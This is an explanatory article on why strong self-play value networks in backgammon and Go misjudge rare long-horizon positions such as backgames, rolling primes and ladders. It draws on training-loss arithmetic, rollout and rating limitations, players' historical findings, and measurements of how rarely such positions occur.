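# Why strong value networks keep misjudging rare long-horizon positions

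## Value networks, self-play and the positions in question

A value network is a neural network that estimates the expected final result of a game from a given position. Programs built around value networks play backgammon and Go better than any human, and they learned largely through self-play, which means training on games they play against themselves. But players and researchers have found families of positions that these programs misjudge badly, including backgames and long rolling primes in backgammon, and ladders and circular groups in Go. Such positions seldom arise in ordinary play. Many also have a long horizon, which means it takes many moves for the outcome to show whether a decision was right.

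### The rules of backgammon

Two players each move fifteen pieces, called checkers, in opposite directions along a track of 24 narrow triangles, called points. Each player's last six points form that player's home board. The first player to bring all fifteen checkers home and then take them off the board ("bear them off") wins. On each turn, a player rolls two dice and moves checkers forward by the numbers rolled. A double gives four moves instead of two. A pip is a distance of one point.

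Two or more checkers on a point block the opponent from landing there. An opponent who lands on a lone checker, called a blot, hits it and puts it on the bar, the ridge down the middle of the board. Its owner must then bring it back in at the far end of the track, inside the opponent's home board, before making any other move. A hit can therefore set the owner back by up to 24 pips. The owner can also lose whole turns, because a player whose numbers both fall on blocked points forfeits the roll.

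A prime is a row of blocked points. No die shows more than six, so a checker behind a six-point prime cannot get out until the prime breaks. The owner of a prime can also roll it forward, moving checkers from the back of the row to the front, until it fills the home board and a checker on the bar cannot enter.

Under GNU Backgammon's *Rules of the Game*, a loser who has borne off at least one checker loses the basic stake. A loser who has borne off none loses a gammon, worth double, or a backgammon, worth triple, if they also have a checker on the bar or in the winner's home board. The doubling cube multiplies these stakes. Before rolling, a player may offer to double the stake, and the opponent either concedes the game at the old stake or accepts and plays on at the new one. Only the player who accepted may make the next double. The number of doubles is unlimited.

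Equity is the average number of points a player wins from a position. With no gammons and no cube, a player who wins three games in four has an equity of 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5.

### What the network computes and how self-play trains it

*PureTD* (Strehl, 2026) fully documents a recent example, a backgammon program of the same name. For every point and each player, the network takes in four numbers: whether there is at least one checker, whether there are at least two, whether there are at least three, and how many there are beyond three. Counts of checkers on the bar and off the board bring the total to 196, and four more inputs describe the state of the doubling cube. From these 200 numbers, four layers with 563,000 adjustable weights compute a single number, the equity of the player whose turn it is, per unit of the current stake. The inputs describe the position before the dice roll and include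 nothing about how it arose.

Many backgammon networks return probabilities instead, and the program turns them into equity:

equity = 2·P(win) − 1 + P(win a gammon) + P(win a backgammon) − P(lose a gammon) − P(lose a backgammon)

Here P(win a gammon) includes the backgammons, so each step up in the size of a win adds one point.

The program chooses a move by running the network on the position after each legal move and taking the move with the highest value. A rule for choosing moves is called a policy. In Go programs, "policy" also refers to a second output of the network, which provides candidate moves for the search.

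Training starts from random weights. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the program that made the method famous. TD-Gammon's first games, with both sides moving at random, often lasted several hundred or several thousand steps, compared with 50 or 60 in normal human play. The network learned to hit, play safe and build blocked points within a few thousand games, and learned subtler ideas after tens of thousands.

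PureTD's training repeats a cycle. In each cycle, the current network plays 1,000 new games against itself. The training program then computes a target for every position in those games, which is the number the network should have returned, and adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to the targets. A full run takes about 250 million games, or about 70 hours on one well-equipped workstation.

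Most targets do not come from the final result of the game. In the later and more accurate phase of PureTD's training, the target for a position x is

y(x) = Σ p(d) · max V(x, d, a)

where d runs over the 21 distinct dice rolls, p(d) is the probability of each, a is a legal play of that roll, and V(x, d, a) is the network's own value for the position that follows. (When the opponent is to move, with values still counted for the same player, the maximum becomes a minimum.) The program looks one turn ahead, assumes the play that the network rates best for each roll, and averages. In the earlier and cheaper phase it uses one random roll in place of all 21. Only at the end of a game does a real result enter the calculation, and from there it works its way back through earlier positions over many rounds. What the fitting reduces is the one-step inconsistency, the gap between the network's value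 for a position and the average of its values one move later.

### Look-ahead, rollouts and tree search

A ply is one player's turn of look-ahead. At 0-ply, the program applies the network directly to the position after each legal play. At 1-ply, it finds the opponent's best reply to each possible roll and averages the network's values for the resulting positions. The numbering varies between programs, and the open-source program Open Sage uses 1-ply for what Strehl calls 0-ply.

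Searching deeply in backgammon takes a lot of computation. Tesauro put the number of continuations at several hundred per ply, and Strehl measured 397 in PureTD's games without the doubling cube. Programs therefore seldom look more than two or three turns ahead during play, and they use the same network to evaluate the positions at the end of that search.

A rollout plays a position out to the end of the game, typically thousands of times with different dice, and averages the results. Tesauro acknowledged the worry that a program with faults will play these games badly, but reported that this had caused little trouble in practice. Experts trusted even an intermediate program's rollouts in "normal" positions "without too much contact". Contact means that the two sides can still hit or block each other, and a backgame has about as much of it as the game allows, so it falls outside that condition.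 Backgammon Galore's *Backgammon Glossary* defines a rollout's convergence value as the number it approaches as the trials increase. That number is the average result of games as this particular program plays them, and it equals the true equity only if the program's mistakes are small or happen to balance.

Go has no dice, and its programs search more selectively. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces the change to 2006, when Monte Carlo tree search replaced the examination of every move with sampling of the promising ones. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined that search with neural networks and beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, by four games to one in March 2016. In such programs, each pass of the search starts from the current position and follows the moves that look best, given the policy output and the values found so far. It adds a new position at the end of the line,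 gets the network's value for it, and averages that value into every position along the way. The number of positions the program examines before moving is its number of visits. More visits deepen the lines that already look good, while a move that starts with a low rating may get hardly any.

### Backgames

A backgame is a plan for a player who has fallen far behind in the race. The player holds two or more points in the opponent's home board and waits there for a late hit. The opponent has to bring fifteen checkers home past those points and bear them off, and may eventually have to leave a blot.

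The hit does not win the game by itself. Robertie (2007), in *Checker Play in Back Games*, treats the stages after it as separate types of position with their own problems. The first is a containment game, in which the player must trap the hit checker. If that works, a bearoff follows, and the right moment to double depends largely on how many checkers the opponent had already taken off.

All this requires timing, which in backgammon means having spare moves to make while waiting. A player who runs out of them has to break up the home board needed to hold the hit checker. Ortega (1993), in *The Back Game*, gives a position in which the backgame player can hit at once but should not. The opponent would have only one checker back and would still block five points in a row, so the hit would change little. The better play strengthens the home board and lets the opponent's position crumble. In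 another of Ortega's positions, an early hit is right because it keeps both of the player's points in the opponent's home board and stops the opponent from completing a six-point prime. Even there, the hit is not meant to trap the checker for good, and any shot that wins the game will come later.

The rules allow a rough estimate of how much later the win comes. A player holding the opponent's two-point and three-point with two checkers on each needs 90 pips to bear those four off, or about eleven rolls at an average of a little over eight pips. The other eleven checkers, at perhaps four pips apiece, need five or six more rolls. Counting the opponent's turns, a win takes more than thirty turns after the hit, unless a double ends the game first, in addition to the turns spent waiting for the hit. Whole games are usually not much longer. Zooescape's *backgammon stats* (2026) show an average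 of 54 rolls over 6.7 million rated games. In the newsgroup thread *Maths isn't usually linear and it isn't usually easy either* (Paul, 2023), Axel Reichert reported that GNU Backgammon, a free program, played about 54 moves a game against itself without the doubling cube and about 42 with it, since players concede many games when the opponent doubles.

In one of Ortega's backgame rollouts, the opponent has already borne off three checkers and offers to double the stake to two points. In 180 trial games, the backgame player won 93 and lost 22 single games, 51 gammons and 14 backgammons. The player won more than half the games but still lost about 0.8 points on average. Accepting the double is nevertheless correct on these figures, since conceding loses a full point. A network evaluating such a position has to estimate accurately the chance of a late hit, the chance of containing the checker,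 and the frequency of gammons when the plan fails. An error in any of these can move the equity by several tenths of a point.

### Liberties, capture and ladders in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty intersections next to a chain are its liberties. When the opponent occupies the last liberty, the whole chain comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A circular group, or "cyclic group" in research papers, is a chain that closes into a ring.

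A ladder in Go is a forced chase. The attacker leaves a chain with one liberty, the defender adds a stone and has two, the attacker takes one away, and the sequence repeats in a diagonal zigzag across the board. If the ladder reaches the edge, the defender loses the whole chain. If it runs into another of the defender's stones, the chain connects to that stone and escapes, leaving the attacker with a string of weak stones. A single stone a dozen lines away can therefore decide the outcome before the chase starts, even though every move in between is almost automatic. The result of a backgame in backgammon is also far off, but it depends on dozens of dice rolls and free choices along the way.

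### What counts as a blind spot

A blind spot is a recognisable class of positions in which an otherwise strong value network is wrong by a large amount and in a consistent direction. The network's value minus the true value, averaged over the class, is far from zero, while its errors on ordinary positions stay small.

Random noise, by contrast, makes estimates too high in some positions and too low in others, so its errors shrink in an average. If Ortega's 180 games count as independent trials, their standard error is about 0.23 points, larger than the 0.19-point difference between accepting the double and conceding. Several thousand more games would settle what those players achieve from the position, but they would not correct a mistake that the players repeat in every game.

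A network that is weak in general plays worse in all kinds of positions. Strehl also trained a PureTD network with one hidden layer instead of four, and it loses 0.158 points a game to the full version. A deficit of that size shows in ordinary games, without testing a special class of positions.

Tesauro found with TD-Gammon that consistent errors can do surprisingly little harm. Its equity estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, which should have ruined its play, yet it chose moves at master level. The candidate plays on any one turn lead to similar positions, so the network misjudges them all by about the same amount and the error cancels when they are compared. The error does not cancel when one candidate leads into the misjudged class and another stays out of it, as when a player must choose between entering a backgame and running for home. Nor does it cancel with the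 doubling cube, because a player decides whether to accept a double by comparing the equity with a fixed loss of one point. Strehl reports rare backgames in which both sides double to enormous stakes. Because the class is recognisable, an opponent who knows about it can also steer the game there.

### How ratings hide a blind spot

The usual summary of backgammon skill is the Performance Rating, an error rate for which lower is better:

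PR = 500 × (total equity lost ÷ number of unforced decisions)

A rating of 1.0 means an average loss of 0.002 points per decision. According to Strehl, a rating of 4 or lower earns the title of Grand Master, only two living players hold the title that requires 2.5, and play below about 2 generally counts as superhuman. PureTD at 0-ply rates 0.80 over 1,000 games against itself, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.84. One ply of look-ahead lowers the rating to 0.40, and two plies lower it to 0.29.

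Suppose a program makes a disastrous error, one that loses half a point, at one decision in 10,000. At around 42 moves a game, it would make this error about four times in 1,000 games. Rated on those decisions alone, the program would score 0.5 × 500 = 250. Averaged over all decisions, the loss is 0.5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00005 points, which adds only 0.025 to the rating after multiplying by 500. PureTD's interval extends 0.04 on either side of its estimate, so a difference of 0.025 would fall within that interval.

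Playing more games would narrow the interval, but it would not reveal whether the extra loss behind a rating of 0.825 comes from one large error or thousands of small ones. The rating also depends on the program used to judge the moves. Strehl's tests measure lost equity with XG++, the strongest standard analysis level of the commercial program eXtreme Gammon, which uses shortened rollouts of its own. If XG++ misjudges a position in the same way as the program under test and prefers the same move, it records no error and the rating does not change.

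## How backgammon players found the misjudged positions

Ratings average over ordinary games, so errors in rare positions barely affect them, and players found these errors one position at a time. A player who disagreed with a program's estimate could play the position against the program, roll it out, consult a newer program or, in a few cases, work out the answer by hand. The first three methods depend on the play of a person or program, which may also be wrong.

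### Early doubts, 2000 to 2004

By 2000, players trusted the programs a good deal. In *Using the Bots*, Woolsey (2000) describes a test in which the commercial program JellyFish played 300 games for significant stakes against each of two leading players, Mike Senkiewicz and Nack Ballard. It finished 58 points ahead of Senkiewicz and 58 behind Ballard. But he warned that the programs had trouble with backgames and with priming battles, in which both players have trapped checkers and whoever runs out of spare moves first must break their block.

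The problem appeared in one of Woolsey's own games, when the opponent held the doubling cube and Woolsey thought the opponent should redouble. JellyFish's rival Snowie, using its network with no look-ahead (which Snowie calls 1-ply), gave the opponent a 48.1% chance of winning and rated a redouble as a mistake of 0.387 points. It rated the mistake as so large that it did not search further. When Woolsey made it look ahead, the estimate rose to 57.8% with one turn of look-ahead (2-ply) and 61.5% with two (3-ply). A rollout gave 62.9% and rated redoubling as the better choice by 0.075 points.

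Later in the same game, Snowie's deepest setting estimated the opponent's equity at 0.436, while a rollout estimated it at 0.689. Woolsey should clearly have accepted a redouble if the first figure was right, but accepting would have been a mistake of more than 0.4 points if the second was.

Rollouts were not reliable in every position, though. In a newsgroup that same month, a player asked whether rollouts had shown that the backgame was no longer a viable strategy. Murphy (2000) replied that players did not trust them unquestioningly in positions with many checkers back, because JellyFish and Snowie tended to undervalue the underdog and often misplayed both sides. Murphy still thought the programs were right to avoid backgames, because backgames lose so many gammons.

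In 2002 an article on Snowie's web site presented three positions to show that version 4 handled backgames better than version 3. Johansen (2002), in *GNU Backgammon on backgames*, tested GNU Backgammon on the same positions. In the first, the program's network alone recommended that the opponent double and the backgame player concede. With two plies of look-ahead, the program no longer recommended doubling, which matched Snowie 4's recommendation.

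GNU Backgammon misjudged the third position even with look-ahead. The player facing the backgame could hit a checker or not, and the program rated hitting 0.054 points better. Johansen then had it play 648 games after each move, stopping each game early and using the network's estimate at that point. Hitting came out about 0.12 points worse, with a standard error of around 0.02 on each figure. So a program's own rollout can reveal its mistake, at least when the misjudgement shows up within a few moves. Johansen ranked Snowie 4 first at backgames, followed by GNU Backgammon, JellyFish and Snowie 3, but added that three positions were too few for a general conclusion. Snowie's promoters had also picked the positions.

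The weakness was common knowledge on GNU Backgammon's mailing list by May 2004. A tester complained that the program had missed several obvious hits in a backgame. The reply, quoted in Anderson (2004), *Good beta release! (Suggestions)*, was that backgames were one of the program's "bad sides" and that JellyFish and Snowie did not play them well either.

### Beating the program on purpose, 2005

Roark (June 2005), in *GnuBG faring poorly in back games*, reported that some players had learned to exploit the weakness by deliberately steering for severe backgames. Their opponent was ParlorBot, an account on the online server FIBS that played with a recent version of GNU Backgammon. Roark attached two games from 15-point matches against the same player. In each, ParlorBot doubled to 2 points, accepted a redouble to 4, redoubled to 8 and accepted a redouble to 16. It lost both games, and each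 16-point loss was enough to lose the match.

Johansen (2005), one of the program's developers, went through the games move by move and explained that a player beats a backgame by building a prime. The prime ruins the opponent's timing before they hit a shot, and a hit does little harm while their home board is weak. ParlorBot repeatedly failed to make its bar-point, the point just outside the home board, which it needed for the prime. On the tenth turn of the first game it hit a checker instead, which Johansen considered its biggest mistake. In the second game it broke its prime for no reason that Johansen could see.

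Some of ParlorBot's moves did not match Johansen's own analysis with GNU Backgammon. Johansen asked how old the version was and whether Roark had entered the look-ahead setting correctly. The program may therefore have played the two games below full strength. Johansen still accepted that it misplayed these positions and said it had misplayed others even worse.

A week later Roark posted a more extreme position. All fifteen of Roark's checkers stood on three points in GNU Backgammon's home board, behind a complete six-point prime. Roark reported that the program, looking two plies ahead, estimated its chance of winning at 99.80%, and that it lost. One loss proves little, since a player with a 99.8% chance of winning still loses one game in 500 on average. But the position is harder for the program than it looks. Roark's checkers cannot move while the prime holds, so waiting does not force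 Roark to break up a home board. The program has to dismantle its prime and bear off past fifteen enemy checkers, and any blot it leaves may be hit.

Roark suspected that the program overvalued positions with many opposing checkers in its home board, and proposed a correction. Let W be the program's estimate of its winning chance and B the number of those checkers. When B is more than 3, the corrected estimate is

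W′ = W × (1 − 0.6 × (B − 3) / 12)

The formula lowers the estimate by a tenth when five checkers are back, and from 99.8% to about 40% when all fifteen are. Roark took the 40% from a rough guess of Johansen's and had no data to fit the formula to. Roark also thought that a proper correction should consider how the checkers were spread among their points. Still, anyone can recognise the kind of position the network misjudges by counting the checkers that are back.

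The best evidence on how often this could be exploited came two weeks later. In *GnuBG faring poorly in backgames*, Adams (2005) disagreed with the program's rollout of a published backgame, played the position out, and concluded that the program did not play it competently. Adams then played several hundred one-point matches on the server GamesGrid against two bots, believing them to be GNU Backgammon at 0-ply and 2-ply. Adams, who claimed to be no great player, won over 60% of the matches by leaving blots everywhere so that the bots would send back as many checkers as possible.

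Adams did not publish a log of the matches. If there were 300 of them, the standard error would be about three percentage points, so 60% would be more than three standard errors above an even score. One-point matches have no doubling, and a gammon is worth no more than a single win, so the bots lost because of how they moved their checkers. But the matches started from the Nackgammon position, in which each player has four checkers at the far end of the track instead of two, and this would have made it easier to get many checkers sent back.

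Adams thought that GNU Backgammon played "normal" backgames well enough. It had trouble when many more checkers were back, as at the start of acey-deucy, a variant in which players bring every checker around the whole board. Players sometimes call such a position a superbackgame. An ordinary backgame has perhaps four or five checkers in the opponent's home board, while Roark's position had fifteen. Heled (2005), who had worked on improving the program's evaluations, replied to Adams and agreed that it could not learn these positions from its own rollouts.

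### Corrections to a textbook

Programs also made errors in ordinary backgames, though smaller ones. Walter Trice began writing the textbook *Backgammon Boot Camp* in 2001 with the help of Snowie 3, the program that Johansen ranked last at backgames. The errata to the Fortuitous Press book list all 26 positions where the result from eXtreme Gammon 2, then the strongest program, contradicts the earlier one. Fifteen of them come from the chapter on backgames.

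Eight of those fifteen are doubling decisions, and in every one the backgame player is stronger than the book said. In four, the opponent should not have doubled. In three, the backgame player should accept a double that the book said to refuse. In the eighth, the backgame player has already hit a shot, and the opponent should concede instead of playing on.

The errors vary widely in size. The eighth decision was wrong by 0.169 points, and Trice had already called Snowie's result for it "very surprising". Refusing a double with a well-timed backgame on the opponent's two-point and three-point was wrong by 0.078, while one mistaken double was wrong by only 0.014. The median error is 0.038 points among the fifteen backgame positions and 0.016 among the other eleven. Fortuitous Press thought ten errors were large enough to need new text in the book, and seven of those were in backgames.

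If each correction had been equally likely to favour either side, the chance of all eight favouring the same side would be one in 128. The eight positions resemble one another, so they are not independent tests, but the pattern matches Murphy's complaint that the programs undervalued the underdog.

The corrections relied on another program's evaluations, and a stronger program could easily change the smallest ones again. Fortuitous Press describes eXtreme Gammon 2 as significantly better at backgames than any earlier program, but the earlier programs played them poorly. At about the same time, players were finding positions that eXtreme Gammon 2 misjudged by far more than a tenth of a point.

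### Bringing a prime home, 2012

In 2012 Tim Chow remarked in a newsgroup that eXtreme Gammon 2 misjudged certain superbackgames even in a full rollout. Another player, Neil Robins, had never seen one, so Chow (2012) replied in *Positions that the bots screw up* with an artificial position from Robertie's book *Advanced Backgammon*. He chose it because a person can work out the answer by hand.

In the book's version of the position, player X has fourteen checkers deep in the home board and one still outside. Directly in front of that last checker, player O holds five points in a row, called a prime, with three checkers on each. X needs a 6 to get past them, and 11 of the 36 possible rolls (31%) contain one. If X misses, O can hit the checker with any roll except double 6. The hit checker then has to enter at the far end of the board, and O has to roll the prime forward, keeping the checker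 trapped behind it, until all of O's checkers are home.

The analysis assumes that O can do this reliably enough to double at once and make X concede. X then wins only by rolling an immediate 6, which happens 31% of the time. A poster called Walt rolled the position out for 1,296 games with eXtreme Gammon 2, which put X's chance of winning at 78% if X had not yet doubled and 62% after X had doubled and O had accepted.

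These estimates led the program to the wrong doubling decision, at least under the same assumption. The players were using the Jacoby rule, under which gammons count extra only after someone has accepted a double. They also allowed beavers, which let a player who receives a double immediately double the stake again and keep the cube. Suppose that X wins a gammon after every 6 and concedes after every miss. X's equity is then

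- without doubling: 11/36 × 1 − 25/36 × 1 = −0.39
- after doubling, if O accepts: 11/36 × 4 − 25/36 × 2 = −0.17
- after doubling, if O beavers: 11/36 × 8 − 25/36 × 4 = −0.33

X should double despite being the underdog, because the chance of a gammon is worth more than the risk. O should beaver, because O is the favourite and beavering doubles the stake. Players call this the Kauder paradox. The rollout estimated X's average result at +1.24 points if O accepted the double, 1.4 points higher than the calculation. By that estimate, O should concede.

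Chow had first posted the position from memory, with O's checkers even further from home. Paul Epstein, another poster, pointed out that a 6 would then nearly always win X a backgammon. X's equity after an accepted double would be 11/36 × 6 − 25/36 × 2 = +0.44, so O should accept but not beaver. Chow agreed that the position was wrong. That version still served the original purpose, because its rollout gave X an equity of +3.54, which implied that O should concede.

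Walt then questioned the assumption that O can bring the prime home. Walt played about 40 games against eXtreme Gammon 2 from the point where X has missed, taking each side about equally often. Moving a prime around the board was harder than expected. Double 4s and double 5s were usually awkward, and a broken six-point block was hard to rebuild. Walt won about two games in three with either side. The wins as X came because the program, playing O, did not form a prime on the far side of the board and later broke up good ones for no visible reason.

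These results can be compared with the rollout. If q is the chance that X still wins after missing the first 6, X's total chance is

P(X wins) = 11/36 + 25/36 × q

Walt's games as O suggest that q is about 1/3, which gives X 54%. The program's games as O suggest about 2/3, which gives X 77%, within a point of the rollout's 78%. With around twenty games on each side, this agreement may be partly luck, but we would expect it if the rollout measured how well eXtreme Gammon handles a rolling prime rather than how good O's position is.

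Walt's results also cast some doubt on the hand calculation. About half of X's wins in Walt's games were gammons. At that rate, X should accept O's redouble after a miss whenever q is above about 1/5, so if Walt's 1/3 were correct, O could not make X concede. Epstein thought Walt had most likely misplayed O's side, and put the chance that Robertie was mistaken at about 20%. Walt later agreed that he had misplayed, having rushed through the games while drinking wine. Chow cited another expert, Casper van der Tak, who thought X should concede.

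X's exact chance therefore remained unsettled. Chow suggested that positions like this could be solved with dynamic programming, which computes exact values by working backwards from finished games, but he said it would work only for a very limited set of positions that hardly ever arise. Robins objected to the whole exercise for a similar reason and wanted to see a position from a real match.

### When two search depths disagree

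Chow's next example is harder to dismiss as artificial because it came from an actual game between friends. O had already borne off eight checkers but had one checker back in X's home board. X held five points in a row in the middle of the track and needed to roll that prime home to trap O's checker. This is the containment stage that follows the late hit in a backgame.

The position is also much harder to work out by hand, so Chow used a different test, in which a friend evaluated a slightly altered version with eXtreme Gammon 2. The program estimated X's chance of winning at 91.76% on its 3-ply setting and 53.04% on 4-ply. The friend concluded that no rollout of the position would mean much. The friend may have mixed up the two players, because the message describes all of X's wins at 3-ply as gammons, and O could not lose a gammon after bearing off checkers. Either way, the two estimates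 differ by nearly 39 percentage points.

A position has only one true value under best play, and more look-ahead does not change it. If two estimates differ by d, at least one must be off by at least d/2. We can therefore tell, without knowing the true value, that at least one of the friend's figures is wrong by more than 19 percentage points.

Players were already using this sign in 2004. In *gnubg backgame failings*, Eberlein (2004) used GNU Backgammon to analyze a backgame in which the program was bearing off and had only two legal plays.

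| Play | 0-ply | 1-ply | 2-ply | 3-ply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear off one checker | 1.114 | 0.303 | 1.007 | 0.269 |
| Bear off two checkers | 1.027 | 0.278 | 0.939 | 0.219 |

The equity falls by about 0.8 points, rises again and falls again. Each extra ply changes which player is about to roll in the positions the network evaluates. The swings would arise if the network overrated the side bearing off when one player was about to roll, but underrated it or overrated it much less when the other was. Eberlein took the swings as evidence of a serious problem with the network's evaluations of such positions, and asked someone to check whether Snowie had it too.

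Bearing off one checker scores highest at every depth, by 0.025 to 0.087 points, so someone looking only at the recommended move would not have noticed the swing. The swing would have mattered for a doubling decision, because the right action is different at 1.1 than at 0.3.

Eberlein also tried a rollout and stopped when the side bearing off began to lose gammons and backgammons. Under the rules, a player who has already taken a checker off cannot lose either, so some of the numbers had to be wrong. Eberlein assumed the cause was a separate programming bug.

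Agreement between depths is weaker evidence than disagreement, because if the network makes a similar mistake in all the positions that the look-ahead reaches, the estimates will agree and still be wrong. Chow also conceded that someone could distrust the depth settings and still accept the rollout, and had no proof that this would be a mistake.

### Runaway doubling between current programs

In 2026, Strehl found a sign of the same weakness while measuring overall strength in millions of games with the doubling cube between PureTD and other programs. About two games per million reached a complicated backgame that, in Strehl's judgement, neither program could play competently, and the two kept doubling. PureTD won one such game against GNU Backgammon at a stake of 2²⁷ points, about 134 million. That game accounted for 84% of all the points won and lost in ten million games and raised PureTD's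 average winnings to about 13 points a game. With each result capped at 128 points, the average was 0.027.

A stake of 2²⁷ takes 27 doubles, with the players taking turns to offer them. Each time, one program rated its position as good enough to double and the other rated its own as good enough to continue. That can happen without a mistake if the dice keep reversing the game, but 27 times in a row is hard to explain that way. Strehl also notes that theorists have constructed positions where endless redoubling appears to be correct, which would leave the equity undefined, though nobody has proved this. The paper does not analyse the positions from the runaway games, so the diagnosis relies on Strehl's description.

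How often games ran away depended on PureTD's opponent.

| PureTD's opponent | Games | Results above 128 points | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Backgammon, 0-ply | 10 million | 13 | 1.3 |
| GNU Backgammon, 1-ply | 10 million | 30 | 3.0 |
| Open Sage, 0-ply | 2 million | 0 | 0 |
| Open Sage, 1-ply | 2 million | 0 | 0 |
| Prob5Jan | 10 million | 0 | 0 |

Prob5Jan, another of Strehl's networks, estimates the probability of each result and uses a standard formula to decide when to double. The Open Sage sessions were shorter, but at GNU Backgammon's rates they should have contained eight or nine runaway games in total. The chance of seeing none would be about one in 5,000.

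Open Sage may still misjudge these backgames, because the stakes keep doubling only when the two programs keep disagreeing about the position. If both overrate the same player, the other will soon refuse a double, and the game will end at an ordinary stake with no sign of a mistake. The table also suggests that look-ahead did not fix the problem. One ply of look-ahead made GNU Backgammon much stronger overall, but its games against PureTD led to runaway doubling more than twice as often, although the counts are small.

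Other recent comparisons could easily miss the problem. Strehl tested PureTD against the program HedgeHog with doubling capped at a stake of 64 for both sides, which rules out runaway stakes. The developer of Raccoon, another recent program, tested it against GNU Backgammon over 18,000 games without the doubling cube. At a rate of two per million games, only about one in 25 samples of that size would include a backgame of this kind.

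There is also no agreed standard for evaluating difficult positions. Strehl gives an example in which a player entering from the bar can hit a checker. Larger versions of PureTD rate the hit slightly above the alternatives, but rollouts with eXtreme Gammon put it at least 0.2 points behind the best one. A GNU Backgammon rollout also rates the hit lower, but only narrowly, while rollouts with the standard PureTD network rate it about 0.1 points higher. The rollout results therefore differ by about 0.3 points, even though Strehl does not classify the position as a backgame.

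## Why self-play seldom reaches these positions

A program that learns only from its own games practices only the positions that arise in them. Complicated backgames seldom arise, and positions with fifteen checkers stuck behind a prime almost never do. The network can misjudge these positions and still be accurate on average, because training weights each error by how often the position occurs.

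### How the training loss weights each position

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a single number, called the loss. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, define it as the average squared error over the positions in the training data. Written as a sum, that is

L = Σ d(x) · (V(x) − y(x))²

where V(x) is the network's value for position x, y(x) is the target, and d(x) is the share of the training data that x makes up. In plain self-play, d(x) is simply how often the current player reaches x. Boige and colleagues warn that a narrow distribution may miss strategically important positions, while a very broad one may waste most of the training on irrelevant ones.

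Now group the positions. If a class of positions makes up a share p of the data, then

L = p · E(class) + (1 − p) · E(rest)

where each E is the mean squared error within that group. Suppose that the class makes up two positions in a million and the network is wrong by a full point on every one of them. The class then adds 0.000002 to the loss. If the typical error elsewhere is 0.05 points, the rest adds about 0.0025. Training could reduce the loss by 0.000002 by learning the whole class perfectly, or by lowering the ordinary error from 0.05 to 0.04998.

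The factor p also scales the gradient, which determines how far and in which direction each training step moves the weights. The network uses the same weights for all positions, so a step that improves its estimates for ordinary positions may also make its estimates for backgames better or worse. Very few steps include a backgame that could correct any error this introduces.

If some setting of the weights matched every target exactly, it would give the lowest possible loss for any p above zero, and enough training might find it, so a small p does not make an error permanent. Frequency matters because networks and training runs are finite. Some error has to remain, and it adds least to the loss in rare positions. Strehl's network had apparently stopped improving, but another 500 million games made it about 0.007 points a game stronger, so the main training run had left errors in ordinary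 positions that could still be reduced.

Rarity is also a bigger problem for backgames because they reverse some of backgammon's usual rules. After the first few moves, nearly every position is new to the network, but it usually evaluates such positions well enough because it has trained on many similar ones. Falling further behind in the race normally lowers a player's equity, but in a backgame it can provide the spare moves needed to keep a home board intact. A network trained almost entirely on ordinary positions will probably treat falling behind as a disadvantage in backgames too.

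Researchers knew about this problem before self-play networks became strong. In *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (1987), Tesauro and Sejnowski trained a network on 3,202 positions in which Tesauro had scored some of the legal moves from −100 to +100. They warned that positions simply collected from actual play would illustrate some principles many times and others hardly at all, so the network would "overlearn" the common principles and fail to learn the rare ones. They recommended removing some of the overrepresented positions and designing examples of the neglected principles.

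That network learned from a person's scores and had no influence over which positions it saw, so the warning concerns frequency alone, not self-play. The network's mistakes also fell into clear categories. It beat Tesauro 11–9 in a 20-game match but made at least one serious blunder in nine of the games. Tesauro and Sejnowski expected a reasonable number of extra examples to fix many of the blunders, but they doubted that a few examples could teach timing, which backgames depend on.

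### How many backgames PureTD may have seen

In Strehl's matches against other programs, about two games per million turned into backgames with runaway doubling. At that rate, PureTD's 250 million training games would have contained about 500 of them.

PureTD trains in rounds of 1,000 games, so one of these backgames would turn up every 500 rounds on average. At around 42 moves a game, the network would train on some 20 million other positions in between. PureTD discards each round's games after using them once, so the network never trains on the same backgame twice. The 500 backgames would also differ from one another, since a player can hold two points in the opponent's home board in 15 different combinations. That averages about 33 games per combination, and differences in timing would divide them further.

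The figure of 500 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the rate comes from games against other programs. None of the ten million games against Prob5Jan, a program Strehl trained in a similar way, ran away. At 95% confidence, that result allows a rate of up to about 0.3 per million, which would mean at most 75 such games in training.

The estimate could also be too low. Strehl counted only games with a result above 128 points, and a backgame can easily end at an ordinary stake. PureTD's training also started with about 18 million one-point matches, in which losing a gammon is no worse than losing a single game, so a backgame is less risky. The earliest games, with nearly random moves, probably sent many checkers back too, but most of the training targets came from the network's own values, which were close to meaningless at that stage. Still, even a hundred times as many backgames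 as estimated would make up only one training game in 5,000.

### Measured frequencies in self-play

Neumann and Gros measured how often positions recur in games played by AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which learns by self-play with tree search. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained small versions of it on several board games. In Connect Four and Pentago, they ranked the positions from most to least visited and found that the frequency of the position at rank n was roughly proportional to

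1 / n^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0

This is Zipf's law, which also describes how often words occur in a language. With α = 1, the position at rank one million occurs a millionth as often as the most common one.

The pattern comes mostly from the game's branching. If every position leads to b equally likely successors, there are b^k possible positions after k moves, each with probability 1/b^k. Ranked by frequency, such a position falls around b^k, so its frequency is roughly one divided by its rank. Neumann and Gros found a similar curve when both sides moved at random, so a long tail of rare positions does not depend on any particular strategy. Strategy can make the distribution more uneven, though. When they made the trained programs choose moves with almost no randomness, a small set of popular games accounted for 75–90% of all positions visited.

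They then compared the networks' values in Connect Four with exact results from a solver. The networks' error tended to be larger on rarer positions, even though the solver needed far less time to solve them. Rarity can therefore explain the larger error, but difficulty, at least for a search program, cannot.

A network can also learn common positions, such as openings, less well when it learns others. In Oware and Checkers, pieces leave the board, so many games end in the same few positions, which are among the most common. Larger networks learned these late positions better but the openings worse, and beyond a certain size they also played worse. Neumann and Gros suspect that the networks forgot the openings because the targets for those positions kept changing during training.

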